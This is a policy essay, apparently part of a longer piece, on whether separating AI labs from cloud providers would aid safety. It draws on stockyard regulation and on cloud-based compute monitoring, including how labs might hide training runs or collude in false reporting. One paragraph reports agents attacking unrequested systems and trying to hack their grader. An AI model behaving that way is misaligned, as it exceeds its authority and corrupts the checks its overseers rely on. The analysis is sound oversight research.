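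Part of the reason was that cattle sales moved away from the terminal yards. IBP and other new packers bought directly from farmers, and nobody tried to bring those sales back to regulated markets, so the half of the Act that worked best ended up governing very little. An AI rule could also end up covering little. The sample cloud bill leaves out companies that use their own data centres, so if the leading labs built enough of their own, the bill would protect only companies that still rented.

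The courts and Congress also weakened the Act. Farmers gained a private right to sue under it in 1976, and cattle feeders brought the first class action in 1996. Several groups of farmers won at trial, some with large jury awards, but lost on appeal. In 2008 Congress told the Department to write a rule explaining what counted as an undue preference. The packers lobbied against it, and for the rest of the Obama administration Congress used budget laws to block nearly every part of the rule that would have had much effect. The Biden administration restarted the rulemaking.

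Net neutrality has had a similar history in a shorter time. The FCC adopted its rule in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. A cloud company that expected the same might reasonably wait out an access rule rather than change its business. Ramzanali's bill guards against this by letting state attorneys general and injured customers sue when federal agencies stop enforcing the rule. The farmers had a similar right to sue, but their cases got no further than the appeals courts.

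## Would separation make frontier AI safer?

Separation would probably make frontier AI only a little safer. An independent cloud provider could tell a regulator when a lab began a large training run, and it would have less reason than a parent company to hide one. But the provider could not see whether the lab had tested its model properly. Inspectors inside the lab could check that without anyone having to sell a business. This is partly guesswork, because no court or legislature has separated an AI company.

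Congress addressed meat safety separately from the packers' decree, by putting federal inspectors in the packing plants in 1906. The inspectors did the same job whoever owned the stockyards. Safety is a separate question for AI too, since an order that made computing cheaper could also make dangerous models easier to build.

### What can a cloud provider see?

The main safety argument for separation builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that governments use cloud providers as overseers, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Cloud providers would protect the models on their machines, record how much computing each customer used, check what customers were doing and cut off those that broke the rules.

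Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they already keep most of the records needed to estimate the size of a training run. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the hours of use and the share of their capacity that the customer probably used. In 2023 a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have taken tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips about three months. Few customers rent that much computing power. Cloud companies can also use data on power use and traffic between machines to help tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one.

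A cloud provider cannot tell which data a lab trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without opening the lab's code and data. Providers promise not to do this without permission unless the law or an urgent repair requires it. Some newer chips can run programs in a sealed area, which might let a lab prove that it ran a test without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully proved this method in everyday use.

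A lab can also spread its computing over several clouds. Each of Anthropic's suppliers sees only its own part of the work, so the clouds would have to compare records to catch a lab that split up a training run.

Ownership matters because a cloud provider that oversees an AI lab has to report honestly. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and the lab belong to one company or have a close partnership, because both gain from fast progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

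Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, compares hiding AI training runs to evading tax. When one company sells to another, both record the sale, and a tax office can compare the records. A company that supplies itself has the only records, and research suggests that such companies can evade tax more easily. Aguirre leaves open whether supplying their own chips would likewise help AI companies hide training runs, but notes that outsiders know less about Google's TPUs than about Nvidia's chips.

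An integrated cloud might also be too strict with its competitors. If Calder, the imaginary company from the draft order, could halt training runs on its cloud, it might report a rival lab's run as suspicious and let its own lab's run continue.

### Would a cloud report its best customer?

An independent cloud company still depends on money from AI labs. SpaceX makes more than half its income by renting AI computing to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

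Suppose SpaceX reported a violation and a regulator then stopped Anthropic from using SpaceX's chips for two months. If Anthropic paid nothing in that time and SpaceX could not rent the chips to anyone else, SpaceX would lose $6.2 billion, based on the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expected to pay. If investigators had a one in ten chance of discovering that SpaceX had kept quiet, the total penalty for silence would have to exceed $62 billion to make reporting cheaper on average.

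Those assumptions are harsh. When computing is scarce, SpaceX could quickly find another customer, and a contract with minimum payments might require the lab to pay during the halt. But the example shows why the government would have to supervise the clouds too. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and possibly licences, which a regulator could threaten to withdraw.

A lab separated from its parent would lose its guaranteed supply of computing, which could help safety because an outsider could then stop the lab. SpaceX's contract to supply Anthropic with computing shows how this might work, since either company can cancel it on 90 days' notice. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX could use this clause in a shortage to demand two or three times the present price, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX,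 replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX would lose income if computing became plentiful.

凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) says SpaceX described its original contract as leaving room to move the capacity back to its own AI business. These are commercial reasons for cutting off a lab, and 90 days is much too slow to stop a dangerous training run. The threat of being cut off could even make a lab less careful, since it might rush to finish training while it still had the chips.

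### Would labs race harder?

Many people worry that competition makes AI labs careless. Aguirre cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, having more teams can increase the danger, and so can giving teams better information about each other's progress.

The model gives a good reason not to split one lab into several, but selling Calder's lab would leave the number of labs unchanged, so any extra racing would have to come from what happened after the sale. A cloud company without its own AI model would readily rent to new labs, and the draft order's equal-terms rule would help them grow. Calder's former lab would have to support itself without a parent's cloud profits, and might release models sooner as a result. In 2024, Aguirre found no empirical research on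 how ties between successive stages of the AI supply chain affect a race, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes an opposite effect. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. If he is right, independent labs can push each other towards caution as well as speed. But he is not a neutral source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

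Amodei also wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress, and says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. One difficulty is antitrust law, because an agreement among rivals to slow down resembles the packers' beef pools. An AI order that copied the packers' ban on combinations could hinder a safety agreement, so it should exempt agreements that the government has approved.

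### Safety budgets and stolen models

A rich parent company can pay for safety work that earns no money. Anthropic has no parent, yet it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend), according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). An independent lab can therefore act cautiously, at least when its sales are growing quickly.

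Waiting could be harder in a bad year. Anthropic's minimum payments to the three largest clouds average nearly $4 billion every six weeks, whether or not it trains a model. It can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, but only if it has enough customers. A parent company could cover the shortfall, but it could also cut the lab's safety budget to please its own shareholders.

The security argument against separation is that more companies would store the weights, which would give thieves more chances to copy them. If each company had an independent 1% chance a year of letting a thief in, the chance of at least one break-in a year would be about 6.8% with seven companies, compared with 1% with one.

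Separation need not add that many companies. Calder's former lab could stay on Calder's cloud, where its weights already are, though two security teams would have to work together. Heim and colleagues point out that large clouds can spend heavily on protection because they spread the cost over many customers, although attackers have still broken into some of them. Aguirre thinks that integrated companies may find strict security rules easier to follow. Anthropic is replacing other companies' software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, which suggests that it sees some danger in depending on outsiders.

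This argument matters most for Google, which trains Gemini on its own chips. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their models on other companies' machines.

### Do labs that own their computing behave better?

Having a rich parent company does not seem to make an AI lab safer. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI a C, and both rent most of their computing. Google DeepMind got a C–, while Meta and xAI, which ran large data centres of their own, each got a D.

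These grades are old, and five companies are too few to show much. Renting is probably not the reason for Anthropic's lead, because Amodei says its founders set out to show that a lab could build AI carefully. Renting also did not prevent the most alarming recent accident, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Still, the grades suggest that owning data centres does little by itself to make a lab careful.

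### Too much power in one company

Separation could also limit what one company can do with a very powerful AI. A company that owns the chips, the cloud and the model can train and run such a system without anyone else's agreement. After a split, at least two companies would have to take part.

This protection is real but could weaken over time. Anthropic's founders would still control their models no matter how many cloud businesses Congress separated, and Anthropic has enough money to build large data centres. To preserve the protection, a law would have to stop labs from owning their computing, as Jayapal's framework may do, but labs would then depend permanently on a few clouds.

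Using clouds as overseers would also give governments more power, because they would see from the records who was building what. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and mention that in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

### Would separation help to enforce Amodei's plan?

Lawmakers have made little use of cloud providers to oversee AI training. The 2023 executive order directed US cloud providers to report very large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train the biggest models and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the state's 2025 law, SB 53, regulates developers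 instead. The EU's AI Act also places its duties for the most capable models on their developers, who must secure both the models and the hardware they run on. A separate EU law sets general cybersecurity rules for cloud providers.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices are no longer enough. Amodei's November proposal has five parts, and an independent cloud would help with some more than others.

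| Amodei's measure | How an independent cloud could help | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A risk assessment before a lab develops a new model or uses one internally | Report that a large training run has begun | Judge the assessment |
| Testing by a federal agency or licensed auditors | Confirm how much computing the lab used | Test the model |
| Evaluators inside the lab with access like an employee's | Give them records to compare with the lab's | Replace them |
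| Speed limits on AI that improves itself | Report a sudden rise in computing use | Tell research from work for customers |
| Government power to block models that are too capable for their safeguards | Switch off the chips if the lab disobeys | Measure what the model can do |

Speed limits would be hardest for a cloud provider to enforce. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. A cloud provider can probably tell that the model is running, but a researcher's request and a customer's request look much the same from outside. An evaluator inside the lab could read the project plans and talk to the staff.

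An independent cloud company would help most in enforcing a government order to halt training, because it could cut off the lab's computing. Companies usually obey such orders, so this matters mainly if the lab's managers hide what they are doing or lose control of their systems. An integrated company's cloud division could also cut off the computing. A law could require that division to keep separate records and obey the regulator directly, and Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself. Such rules would provide much of the benefit without a sale, though the same executives would still run both the cloud division and the lab.

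Separation could also leave a safety gap, because the draft order lets Calder keep training models for its own operations. A model that designs better chips could help build still more capable AI, even if Calder never sold the model. Amodei's risk assessments would cover internal use, and an order for Calder should cover it too.

A sensible first step would be to require every large cloud provider, integrated or not, to report large training runs, and to put inspectors inside the labs. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, so a state could try the reporting requirement first. If inspectors then caught an integrated company falsifying its cloud's records to protect its own lab, the government would have much better grounds for separating the two businesses.
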